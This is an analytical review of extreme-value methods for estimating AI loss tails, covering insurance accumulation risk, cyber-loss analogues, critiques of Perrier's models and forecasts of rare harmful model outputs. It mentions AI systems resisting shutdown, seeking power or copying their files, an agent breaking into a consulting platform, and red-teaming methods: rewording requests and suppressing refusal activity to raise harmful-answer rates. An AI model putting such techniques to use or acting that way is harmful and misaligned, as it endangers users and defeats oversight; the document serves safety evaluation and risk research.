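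The release of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, is even harder to measure. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company initially restricted access so that others could repair their software before criminals obtained similar capabilities. The cost of the release could include emergency repairs, delayed products and any later attacks that used the model, but Trout and colleagues give no figure. A database of losses might omit the release, and a database of hazards could list it without a size.

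Counting deaths avoids some of these problems but creates others. A wrongful-death case over one person has a severity of one death. Trout and colleagues expect some current cases to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each, partly because the defendants are rich and the people who died were young. Two identical failures could therefore have very different monetary severities depending on who built the system.

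The severity of injuries and the size of payments can move in opposite directions, as they have in medicine. American anaesthetists have pooled malpractice claims for decades to learn how to prevent accidents. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%, while the average payment per paid claim rose.

### When one failure reaches many companies

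*Accumulation risk* is the risk that one cause produces many losses at once. Trout and colleagues estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, provide the models for more than 80% of AI deployments. Three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing services that AI agents run on. In 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable and reversed the change a week later because many users found the model too flattering. A more damaging change could just as quickly reach every business that used the affected model.

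Suppose that 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. If the failures are independent, an insurer that covers all the companies expects to pay $10 million a year and has less than a 0.2% chance of paying more than $20 million. Suppose instead that three providers each serve a third of the companies, and that failures occur only at the providers and affect all of a provider's customers. If each provider has a 1% chance of failing in a year, the expected payment is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 97% of years and at least $333 million in the other 3%.

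A ten-year record has a 74% chance of containing no failure that costs 333 companies $1 million each. If one did occur and a database listed each company's loss separately, a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to those losses would miss the $333 million event.

It is unclear how much using several providers protects companies. Trout and colleagues note that most application developers keep a backup with another provider and that each provider offers several families of models. According to a St. Gallen study for the insurer Zurich, such diversification can give false security, because different models often have similar training data and designs and may fail in the same way. Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* reports that the study drew on 50 expert interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own managers. Interviews can identify a plausible weakness but cannot measure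 how often models fail together.

A shared provider is only one source of accumulation. A court ruling could increase the liability of thousands of companies on the same day, and malicious instructions could spread from one AI agent to another. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could affect nearly all AI agents, but Trout and colleagues say none had yet caused a major loss.

Leung and colleagues regard dependence on a few models as the one genuinely new obstacle to insuring AI. They use six criteria for *insurability*:

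1. Losses occur by chance.
2. Insurers can assess their probability and severity.
3. Losses are independent of one another.
4. The largest possible loss has a limit.
5. Both insurer and customer can accept the premium.
6. Customers do not cause losses deliberately or become careless because they have insurance.

A failure at a major provider violates the third criterion, and the lack of severity data makes the second hard to meet. Eling similarly considers operational errors with clear causes and limited losses manageable, but thinks simultaneous failures and extreme scenarios with little historical data are much harder to insure.

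Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion, such as the failure of a widely used supplier. They expect virtually no private cover for larger catastrophes, among which they include AI-enabled bioterrorism and loss of human control over AI. For comparison, they put US losses at tens of billions of dollars for the 2024 CrowdStrike software outage, about $150 billion for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and $20 trillion for the COVID-19 pandemic.

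The $50 billion line reflects how much private markets could pay, not how often AI would cause such a loss. It is also far beyond the existing records, at 500 times the $100 million total that Allianz expects from the kinds of case it is already tracking. Extending a Pareto tail that far divides the probability by 500 if α is 1 and by 250,000 if α is 2.

Whether an event crosses the line also depends on which losses are counted. Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI disaster that caused about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce US economic output by several trillion dollars over five years if insurers withdrew cover, businesses stopped adopting AI and investors sold their holdings.

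### What a usable loss record would contain

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers share a database with fields for the type of AI system, the type of harm, estimated losses, the organisations affected, root causes, technical logs and dates. A GPD analysis would need much of this information, and rules for recording it consistently.

| Information | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Loss in a stated unit, with a range and a note of whether it is a claim, an award or a payment | Calculate the excesses |
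| Level above which the database contains nearly every loss | Set the lowest usable threshold |
| Identifier shared by all losses with the same cause | Combine them into one event |
| Dates of the failure, its discovery and the final payment | Detect trends and allow for unsettled cases |
| Model, task, cause and safeguards | Separate mechanisms that may have different tails |
| Amount of AI use | Calculate the rate of losses per unit of use |

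Unsettled cases matter most if large losses take longer to resolve than small ones, because a record of only settled cases would then make the tail look too light. Information about safeguards can also explain large differences in losses. Allianz reports that an AI-enhanced ransomware attack that progresses to data theft and encryption can cost 1,000 times as much as one the victim detects and contains early. A series of small losses could therefore reflect either weak attacks or good detection, and the two explanations would lead to different forecasts of losses if detection later failed.

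Incident records should also include near misses, although these have no loss to include in a GPD fit. In one case, an autonomous agent exploited a flaw in an AI platform used by more than 40,000 people at the consulting firm McKinsey, and within two hours it could read and alter the platform's database. CSIS proposes a federal incident database modelled on the US system for reporting aviation safety problems. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers would voluntarily report embarrassing near misses, and want governments to require the disclosure of severe incidents. The EU's AI Act already requires some reports of serious incidents, but much of that information will go only to regulators.

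Insurers have sometimes estimated risks with very few past losses to go on. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers put the frequency of serious reactor incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, and a later study found that this was the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time had estimated one in 20,000. Trout and colleagues credit part of the insurers' accuracy to their engineers and site inspections. However, the insurers were estimating frequency rather than severity, and reactors change much more slowly than AI systems.

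Trout and colleagues expect data on AI losses to become outdated within months, partly because the length of tasks that agents can complete on their own is doubling about every four months. The industry example needed 225 exceedances for a standard error of 0.1. Collecting that many in one year would require almost half of the 453 incidents in the MIT count for 2025 to be large losses of known size. Collecting them over several years would mean combining losses from systems with very different capabilities and uses.

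## AI loss tails taken from assumptions or from other hazards

Without a usable record of AI losses, an analyst can take a tail from a better-documented hazard, ask experts to choose one, or derive one from a theory of how AI systems fail. Elija Perrier of the University of Technology Sydney proposed versions of all three approaches in two 2025 papers.

### A lookalike distribution with an added tail

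Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, starts from a process that resembles the AI system and already has a record. One example is a warehouse that switches from conventional picking machines to AI-driven robots. The robots follow the old machines' distribution with probability 1 − ε. With a small probability ε they fail badly, and the size of the failure comes from a heavy-tailed distribution such as a GPD:

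P(X > x) = (1 − ε) · P_old(X > x) + ε · P_GPD(X > x).

Perrier calls this mixture of two mechanisms a *lookalike* distribution. Experts choose ε and ξ according to how prone they think the AI system is to rare failures. They also have to choose σ, which the formula does not specify.

To see which judgment matters most, suppose an AI system fails 1,000 times a year. Ordinary failures never cost more than $1 million, and the costs of extreme failures follow a GPD that starts at zero, with σ = $1 million.

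| ε | ξ | Average time between losses above $10 million | Average time between losses above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 36 years | 251,000 years |
| 1% | 0.5 | 3.6 years | 25,100 years |
| 10% | 0.5 | 4 months | 2,510 years |
| 1% | 0.25 | 15 years | 400 million years |
| 1% | 1 | 1.1 years | 100 years |

A tenfold change in ε always changes the frequency tenfold. Raising ξ from 0.5 to 1 makes losses above $10 million about three times as frequent, but makes losses above $1 billion 251 times as frequent. The two changes have the same effect at about $37 million. Below that level the experts' choice of ε matters more, and above it their choice of ξ does. (Doubling σ makes billion-dollar losses about four times as frequent when ξ is 0.5.)

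Perrier suggests revising ε and ξ as data on the AI system arrive. The data would correct ε much sooner than ξ. With ten extreme failures a year, one year of data gives an estimate of ε with a standard error of about a third of its value. Distinguishing a ξ of 0.5 from a ξ of 1 by two standard errors takes 36 extreme failures, or nearly four years. If ε is 0.1%, there is only one extreme failure a year, and it takes 36 years.

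Few experts have any intuition about ξ. They could more easily say what share of failures above $10 million would also exceed $100 million. In a Pareto tail, the answers "one in 5", "one in 10" and "one in 20" correspond to a ξ of 1.43, 1 and 0.77. Defending one of these answers over the others seems hard for failures that have never happened. Yet if the same tail extends to $10 billion, the probability that a failure above $10 million also exceeds $10 billion ranges from 1 in 125 to 1 in 8,000, depending on the answer.

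Expert scenarios were already a common way for banks to estimate operational losses, and the Basel II rules required banks to combine them with loss data, as Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) note in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*. But banks had thousands of recorded losses to use alongside the scenarios.

Perrier also describes a version with no added tail. The analyst starts with the old machines' distribution, re-estimates it as the robots produce data, and switches to a heavier tail if a goodness-of-fit test rejects the current one. This works for ordinary performance but gives little warning of rare failures. If one outcome in 1,000 is extreme, the first 1,000 outcomes have a 37% chance of containing none, and the old distribution may fit well until one occurs.

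### A simulated warehouse

Perrier illustrates the approach with a hypothetical business that forecasts demand, picks goods and delivers them. Each AI component usually performs better than the one it replaces but has a small chance of an extreme failure. The simulation uses lognormal, Pareto and Weibull distributions for these failures instead of a GPD. It links the three stages with a *copula*, which correlates their outcomes directly, and with a *Markov chain*, which moves the business between states such as normal operation, minor failure and major failure.

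| Model and use of AI | Mean | 95% value at risk | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula, no AI | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| Copula, AI in picking only | 10.9 | 37.8 | 44.8 |
| Copula, AI in all stages | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain, no AI | 39.6 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| Markov chain, AI in picking only | 40.4 | 127.6 | 165.6 |
| Markov chain, AI in all stages | 43.9 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

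The units of time or cost are arbitrary. In the copula model, using AI in all stages lowers the value at risk but raises the expected shortfall, so a manager who looked only at the value at risk would miss the added risk.

Using AI only in picking improves every measure in the copula model but worsens every measure in the Markov chain. Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the mean and makes the tail heavier, but the mean rises in the Markov chain. Perrier also built the extreme failures into the model, so the heavier tail is not a finding.

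One of those failures isn't extreme, because its errors are smaller on average than ordinary ones. Ordinary AI forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10%, so their average size is about 8%. The rare, supposedly large errors follow a lognormal distribution with a mean of only 3.7%, which produces larger errors than the normal distribution only very far out in its tail.

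### Cyber losses as the nearest analogue

Cyber incidents are the obvious hazard to borrow a loss tail from. Like AI incidents, they involve software, and one flaw can affect thousands of companies. Insurers have been collecting records of them for years, but analysts disagree on how heavy the tail of cyber losses is.

Malavasi and colleagues used Advisen's commercial database of 132,126 cyber events from 2008 to 2020. Only 3,792 of them, fewer than 3%, had both a known financial loss and the company information the analysis needed. Hill estimates of the tail index were below 0.5 for most types of incident and most industries, so ξ was above 2 and the mean was infinite.

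Those estimates may be too high, because the Hill estimator overestimates ξ when the tail is not yet a pure Pareto. The GPD fits in the same study may also include losses that are not in the tail. For each type of incident, Malavasi and colleagues chose the lowest threshold at which a test did not reject the GPD. For phishing and similar frauds, this kept all 179 losses, the smallest of which was about $800. The test may have lacked the power to reject the GPD.

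The shares of losses above different levels suggest a lighter tail. In *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), which also uses Advisen data, 5% of losses exceed $10 million, 1.4% exceed $100 million and 0.17% exceed $1 billion. The drop in share from $10 million to $100 million implies a tail index of 0.55 and a ξ of 1.8. The drop from $100 million to $1 billion implies a tail index of 0.92 and a ξ of 1.1, but this estimate is rough because 0.17% of 3,792 losses would be only about six.

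A more recent estimate concerns events that hit several organisations at once, which matter most for accumulation risk. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 such events, which accounted for over 5,000 claims. Deductibles and limits distort insured losses, so Henderson and colleagues measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. The four events in the data known to have cost about $1 billion or more were all among the ten largest by this measure.

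The fitted power law has a density exponent of 1.74, which gives a tail index of 0.74 and a ξ of about 1.35. A lognormal and a power law with an exponential cutoff fitted slightly better on average, but the differences were not significant. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

Their ξ describes the number of victims, not the financial cost. If an event's cost grew only as the 0.7 power of its number of victims, ξ for the cost would be 0.95 and the mean cost would be finite. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that larger data breaches cost less per record, which is some reason to expect cost to grow more slowly than the number of victims.

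They estimate that an event 100 times as large as the 2023 MOVEit breach, the largest in their data, would cost around $200 billion and occur about every 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. The 206 and 621 years are the mean and standard deviation of the return periods from 10,000 resamples of the data. Averaging return periods instead of yearly rates makes large events look too rare. Applying the fitted exponent to their estimate of 4.2 years for an event the size of MOVEit gives a return period of about 127 years.

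The next table shows how the disagreement affects estimates for a cyber event that has already passed $1 billion. The lognormal in the last row matches the Advisen shares above $2 million (15%) and $1 billion. It also gives 6.3% above $10 million and 1.3% above $100 million, close to the recorded 5% and 1.4%.

| Tail | Probability that an event above $1 billion also exceeds $100 billion |
|---|---|
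| Tail index 0.5 (upper end of most Hill estimates) | 1 in 10 |
| Tail index 0.74 (victims of multi-company events) | 1 in 30 |
| Tail index 0.92 (losses from $100 million to $1 billion) | 1 in 68 |
| Lognormal | 1 in 230 |

The direction of change is also disputed. Malavasi and colleagues found that the mean and median loss rose between 2008 and 2020. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2022), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, combined Advisen with two other databases and found that losses had shifted towards smaller amounts.

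Insurers' figures for the first half of 2025 also differ. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) reports that the severity of claims fell by more than half, and credits large companies' spending on security. McGowan's *New insights on the evolving threat landscape* (2025) reports that claims at Resilience, another insurer, fell by 53% but successful attacks cost 17% more than before. The two insurers have different customers, so both accounts can be true, but an analyst who used one insurer's figures to estimate the other's losses would start from the wrong trend.

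### What carries over from cyber to AI

Of the features of cyber risk, dependence on shared suppliers carries over best to AI, because a faulty change to a widely used model could reach many companies at once, as the CrowdStrike update did in 2024. Contagion may carry over too. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) treats a cyberattack as an infectious disease spreading between companies, and finds that the tail of an insurer's daily losses thickens as the attack becomes more severe. Malicious instructions could spread between AI agents in a similar way.

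The frequency of cyber events does not carry over to AI, because it depends on how many people use the technology and how many criminals attack it. Cyber databases also mostly record companies' financial losses, whereas an AI system that drives vehicles or gives medical advice can kill people, and a ξ for company losses provides no information about the tail of a death toll.

The way people respond is the hardest feature of cyber losses to transfer to AI. Henderson and colleagues recount that during the NotPetya attack of 2017, companies not yet infected switched off their computers. Responses like this can stop an event from growing and make the tail lighter than a power law. Companies could also disconnect a faulty AI system if they noticed the fault in time. If they noticed late, or could no longer run their business without the system, the AI tail could be heavier than the cyber tail.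 Most cyber records would be a poor guide to losses from a system that worked to prevent its own shutdown.

Knowing a hazard's category may not help to predict severity. In *Cyber Risk Taxonomies*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2024) fitted GPDs to five years of cyber losses at a time and used them to forecast the severity of the following year's losses. They let the parameters depend on the type of incident, using several common classifications. The forecasts were often no better than those made with randomly assigned types or with no types, although types did help to forecast frequency.

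If knowing whether a loss came from phishing or a data breach helps so little in predicting its severity, then classifying AI failures as a kind of cyber risk is weak support for any particular ξ. The result could also mean that tails are similar across very different causes, which would make it safer to borrow a tail estimate from another hazard. But Malavasi and colleagues warn that such tests can have low power, so their result does not establish that similarity either.

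### A tail derived from a critical threshold

The second paper, Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive a heavy tail without any loss data. It uses catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how a gradual change in conditions can cause a sudden jump in a system's state. The argument has five steps:

1. A parameter a varies at random around a critical value a_c. It could represent computing power, the system's autonomy or the intensity of attacks on it. (Perrier writes α and α_c, but α here is the tail index.)
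2. Below a_c, the system's state x stays near zero, which is safe. Above a_c, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a large x.
3. The loss Y is zero below a_c. Above it, the loss grows like x^p.
4. Close to the critical value, x is proportional to a power of the distance d = a − a_c. The power is either −m or m, so the loss is proportional to d^(−mp) or d^(mp).
5. Each level of loss corresponds to a value of a, so the probability of a large loss follows from the distribution of a. Perrier concludes that the tail is "asymptotically Pareto-like" and matches ξ to 1/(mp).

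The sign of the exponent in step 4 determines whether the conclusion holds. The analysis below checks Perrier's equations and does not come from the paper.

Suppose first that the loss is C · d^(−mp) for some constant C, so that it grows without limit as a approaches a_c from above. The loss then exceeds y only when d lies between zero and (C/y)^(1/(mp)). For large y this is a very narrow range, over which the probability density of a is practically constant. If f is the density at a_c, then

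P(Y > y) ≈ f · (C/y)^(1/(mp)).

This is a Pareto tail with ξ = mp. The result requires only that f is positive, so even a parameter with a light tail or a strict upper limit produces heavy-tailed losses. It is mathematically sound but describes an odd hazard, in which the harm is worst immediately after the system crosses the critical value and shrinks as the system moves further beyond it.

Now suppose that the loss is C · d^(mp), so that it starts at zero and grows with distance. Then

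P(Y > y) = P(d > (y/C)^(1/(mp))).

Large losses now require a to be far above a_c, so the tail of the loss depends on the tail of a. If a has a Pareto tail with shape ξ_a, the loss has shape ξ = mp · ξ_a. If a has a lighter tail, so does the loss. The table shows the results for mp = 0.5.

| Loss proportional to | Distribution of a | ξ of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| d^(−0.5) | Any with a positive density at a_c | 0.5 |
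| d^0.5 | Pareto tail with ξ_a = 0.5 | 0.25 |
| d^0.5 | Exponential | 0 |
| d^0.5 | Uniform, with an upper limit | −1 |

If one crossing in 100 exceeds a given level, about one in 400 exceeds twice that level in the first row, compared with one in 100 million in the third.

Perrier switches between the two cases. The proof assumes the first case, in which x grows without limit as a approaches a_c from above. The main example, a *fold*, is an instance of the second case, with x proportional to the square root of d, and the later equations for the loss also use the second case's positive exponent.

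The theorem matches neither case. It equates P(Y > y) with the probability that a exceeds a_c by at least an offset η(y), and requires the offset to shrink to zero as y grows. In the first case the offset shrinks, but large losses occur when d is *smaller* than the offset. In the second case large losses occur when d is at least the offset, as the theorem requires, but the offset grows with y. Taken literally, the theorem implies that every crossing of a_c causes an infinite loss, because P(Y > y) never falls below the probability of crossing a_c, however large y is.

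Perrier's rule also inverts ξ in the first case, because 1/(mp) is the tail index and the shape ξ is its reciprocal, mp. When mp = 0.5, the rule gives ξ = 2 and an infinite mean, but the correct value is ξ = 0.5, for which the mean is finite.

The fold example also lacks the jump described in step 2. Its equation is V = x³ − ax, and the system settles where V has a local minimum. For positive a, the minimum is at x = √(a/3), which grows smoothly from zero as a increases. For negative a there is no minimum, so the safe state that should exist below the critical value is missing.

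Perrier acknowledges that different distributions of a can lead to different tails and that the GPD result needs a suitable distribution. With that condition, the second case is correct. But the losses then have a heavy tail because a is assumed to have one, so the theory only moves the assumption from the losses to a.

A system that crosses a tipping point could also jump to a new state, with every crossing costing about the same, say $10 billion. This is perhaps the most natural picture of a tipping point, and it produces no Pareto tail. The analyst would need to estimate the probability and cost of a crossing, and a GPD fitted to smaller losses would provide neither.

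Perrier advises monitoring the parameter and keeping it away from the critical value. This makes sense in all these cases because no loss occurs while the parameter is below that value. But someone must first identify the parameter and its critical value, and Perrier calls the parameter's meaning an open question. Computing power is doubtful as a random variable because developers choose it and usually increase it. A parameter that rises every year will eventually cross any fixed threshold, so the relevant question is when.

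### Comparing decisions with an assumed tail

The best argument for these models is that they make assumptions explicit, so other people can change them and see whether a decision changes. In the first example, ε = 1% gives ten extreme failures a year. Suppose one safeguard halves that number and another limits each loss to $100 million, for instance by restricting how much money or equipment the system controls.

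| ξ | Expected yearly cost of extreme failures, no safeguard | Half as many failures | Each loss limited to $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $13.3 million | $6.7 million | $13.3 million |
| 0.5 | $20 million | $10 million | $19.6 million |
| 0.9 | $100 million | $50 million | $39 million |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite | $46 million |

Halving the number of failures is better if ξ is below about 0.87, and limiting the losses is better above that, so a rough estimate of ξ can be enough to choose between them. Most estimates of ξ for cyber losses are above 1, and someone who believes that AI losses resemble them would therefore favor limiting the losses.

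*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses assumed losses to compare insurance policies for AI agents. With no claims history available, it bases the dollar amounts on 31 public cases. Its method prices each task according to the customer, the assets at stake and the agent's recorded actions. In a simulation of 25,000 tasks, the average pricing error was $569 with this method, compared with $17,700 when the whole product had one price. But the simulator generated both the "true" expected losses and the recorded actions, so the small error shows that the method can recover assumed losses, not that an insurer could predict real claims as accurately.

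Xu and colleagues also tested controls on 1,000 records of real coding agents. Reviewing or blocking an action when the expected saving exceeded the cost reduced the average of the worst 5% of claims by 72%, again using assumed dollar amounts. Experts accepted 295 of 300 risk labels unchanged. Xu and colleagues take this as support for the labels but not for the size of the losses. They present their results as evidence about which policies work better, not as final insurance rates.

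That is a reasonable limit on what such models can support. If all the assumed losses were too low by the same factor, the ranking of policies might well stay the same. An error in ξ is more serious because it changes the largest losses far more than the others. The simulated portfolio uses a lognormal distribution for severity, which always has a finite mean. A policy that ranks first under that assumption would need to be retested with a heavier tail before anyone relied on it to prevent a catastrophe.

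## Extreme-value forecasts of rare AI model behaviour

Data on how an AI model behaves are much easier to obtain than data on the losses it causes, because a developer can send the model as many test queries as its budget allows. Extreme value methods can use the results to forecast behaviour too rare to appear in the tests. These methods forecast the probability of the behaviour, not the size of any harm that follows.

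### Elicitation probability

A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the probability that a single answer to it shows a given behaviour.

Testing a model with one answer per query can miss harmful answers that it gives only rarely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

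Small probabilities matter because people send language models billions of queries a day. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a behaviour, a million queries have a 63% chance of producing it at least once.

### A straight line through the ten highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number of queries. Most of them worked at the AI developer Anthropic, and they tested the company's own Claude models. Their method has five steps:

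1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate the share of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of those shares, so that log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, and convert that score back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

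The straight line is a GPD with ξ = 0. If the scores above a threshold u follow a GPD, then

log P(score > u + y) = log P(score > u) − (1/ξ) · log(1 + ξy/σ).

As ξ approaches zero, the last term becomes y/σ and the graph becomes a straight line with slope −1/σ. A positive ξ would flatten the line at higher scores, while a negative ξ would steepen it towards an upper limit. Jones and colleagues therefore fix ξ at zero and in effect estimate only the scale.

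They justify this choice by analogy with scaling laws, the observed pattern in which a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the amount of computation or data used in training. They suggest that trying more queries resembles doing more training. The analogy is a reason to try the straight line but doesn't prove that ξ is zero, and they propose testing the fit of other extreme-value distributions in future work.

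Suppose, for example, that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 100 million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 1 million. Under the straight-line assumption, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, which here is three quarters. The next table compares this forecast with two GPDs that match it at both levels but have a different ξ.

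| Number of queries | Worst query, ξ = −0.2 | Worst query, ξ = 0 | Worst query, ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 6,400 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 70 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 6,100 | 1 in 12 | Almost certain |

Ten scores are too few to distinguish ξ = 0 from ξ = −0.2, because the standard error of an estimate of ξ from ten excesses is about 0.3. Setting ξ to zero implies that, with enough queries, someone will find one that produces the behaviour almost every time. With ξ = −0.2, no query in this example could produce it with a probability above about 1 in 4,700.

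Converting the probabilities to scores is still clearly better than fitting a GPD to the raw probabilities. Between the two test levels, queries that are ten times rarer have an elicitation probability 100 times as high, which looks like a Pareto tail with ξ = 2. Extending that tail beyond a million queries would give probabilities above 1.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries requesting harmful information about each of 19 chemical and biological subjects. In most tests, they defined the behaviour as producing one fixed sentence that contained harmful information, because they could calculate its probability without sampling answers. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of the behaviour for any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

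Their baseline was a lognormal model, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Result | Straight line through ten highest scores | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Average log error, all test sizes | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Average log error, 100 test queries | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Average log error, 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

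The errors are in powers of ten, so 1.7 means a factor of 50 and 2.4 a factor of 250. Adding test queries improved the straight-line fit much more than the lognormal fit, which mostly describes ordinary queries however many there are. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average log error was 1.7, so the other 28% must have missed by a typical factor of more than 2,000. A developer that makes one forecast before a release cannot tell which group that forecast belongs to.

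With 1,000 test queries, the error was about the same for 90,000 later queries (1.2) as for 10,000 (1.3). This is encouraging, but the 100,000 queries per subject allow only one trial with 90,000 later queries, compared with nine trials with 10,000.

The straight line beat the lognormal by more when forecasting how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability, such as 50%. Its average log error was 0.8, compared with 3.7 for the lognormal. A modest error in the height of the tail causes a large error in the number of queries above a fixed level.

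In a smaller experiment that came closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and checked whether they contained a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts' average log error was only 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. In cases where no test query produced the information in at least 50% of answers but a later query did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

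Jones and colleagues also tested multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own files elsewhere, using 100,000 versions of the instructions that a developer gives a model for a particular application. The extreme-value forecast for the worst version had an average log error of 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal forecast. These errors are small partly because the probabilities were higher, and a forecast cannot overestimate a true value of 50% by more than a factor of two. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

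None of the experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, which they say requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. But distance on the graph is a poor guide to uncertainty, as the billion-query forecasts in the example above show.

### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

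The fixed sentences were a shortcut that left out the many other ways a model can express the same harmful information. Sampling real answers avoids this problem but requires many samples when harmful answers are rare. If a query's elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 500 sampled answers include no harmful one.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with *importance sampling*, which samples from a distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects for the difference. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, for example by weakening the pattern associated with refusals. They sample k answers from the unsafe version and estimate the original model's elicitation probability as

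(1/k) · Σ h(x) · P_original(x) / P_unsafe(x).

Here x is an answer, h(x) is 1 if a second model classifies x as harmful and 0 otherwise, and the two probabilities are those of producing exactly x. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely as under the original model. In 500 samples, about 250 are harmful and each counts as 1/5,000, so the estimate is 250/5,000/500, or 1 in 10,000.

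The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. If the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original model does give, most samples will miss that kind and the estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per query, which is too few to confirm their smallest estimates, some as low as 5 in a trillion.

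The estimated probability of a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a request is worded. A language model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective, which gave 7,725 queries. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from about 1 in 8 million for the original wording to 28% for the most effective rewrite.

To forecast the worst of n new queries, Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 to an evaluation set and the other 70% to a simulated deployment. The probability that at least one new query exceeds a level τ is

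1 − F(τ)^n,

where F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries at or below τ. They describe the forecasts as reliable and show the agreement in a graph, but give no numerical error. The test was also fairly easy. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and a random split would usually put different wordings of the same request in both.

This forecast uses the empirical distribution instead of a GPD, so it cannot extend beyond the highest evaluation estimate. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in the method of Jones and colleagues, which can extrapolate further. This would replace the fixed sentences with better data but would still assume that ξ is zero.

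### GPDs in reinforcement learning

Other researchers fit GPDs during training instead of testing. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. If it trains in a simulator, every attempt has a loss of known size, so severity data are plentiful.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, trained a program to limit losses on a financial option in a simulated market with rare price jumps. They trained it to minimise the expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases. Only 50 of 50,000 simulated attempts fall in that group, so a plain average of them is unstable. They instead fitted a GPD to the losses above a threshold between the 80% and 99% quantiles, which uses at least 500 losses.

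Under normal market conditions, the program performed about as well as one trained on the plain average. In the most extreme 0.1% of market outcomes, its mean error was 10.03, compared with 17.49 for the other program. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that this does not show an equal reduction in overall risk. Their procedure restricts ξ to between 0 and 0.5, so it cannot fit a heavier tail with a higher ξ.

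Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to complete tasks while keeping the total penalty for unsafe actions below a limit. They fitted a GPD to total penalties above the average and required the average plus a high quantile of the fitted excess to stay below the limit. These robots broke the limit less often than robots trained with several existing methods, even when each fit used only 20 total penalties. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a GPD may fit poorly when extreme penalties are close to normal ones, which is a real possibility with a threshold as low as the average.

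In both cases, a rough tail estimate improved training, but a tail fitted to 20 costs would be far too imprecise to forecast a catastrophe. The simulators also produce only the kinds of loss that their designers included.

### How real use differs from a test

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, a version of the stationarity assumption. They acknowledge that users may adapt to the model. Someone who finds a query with an elicitation probability of 1% can send it 100 times, for a 63% chance of success, and then share it with others. The most dangerous queries therefore become more common than in a random sample.

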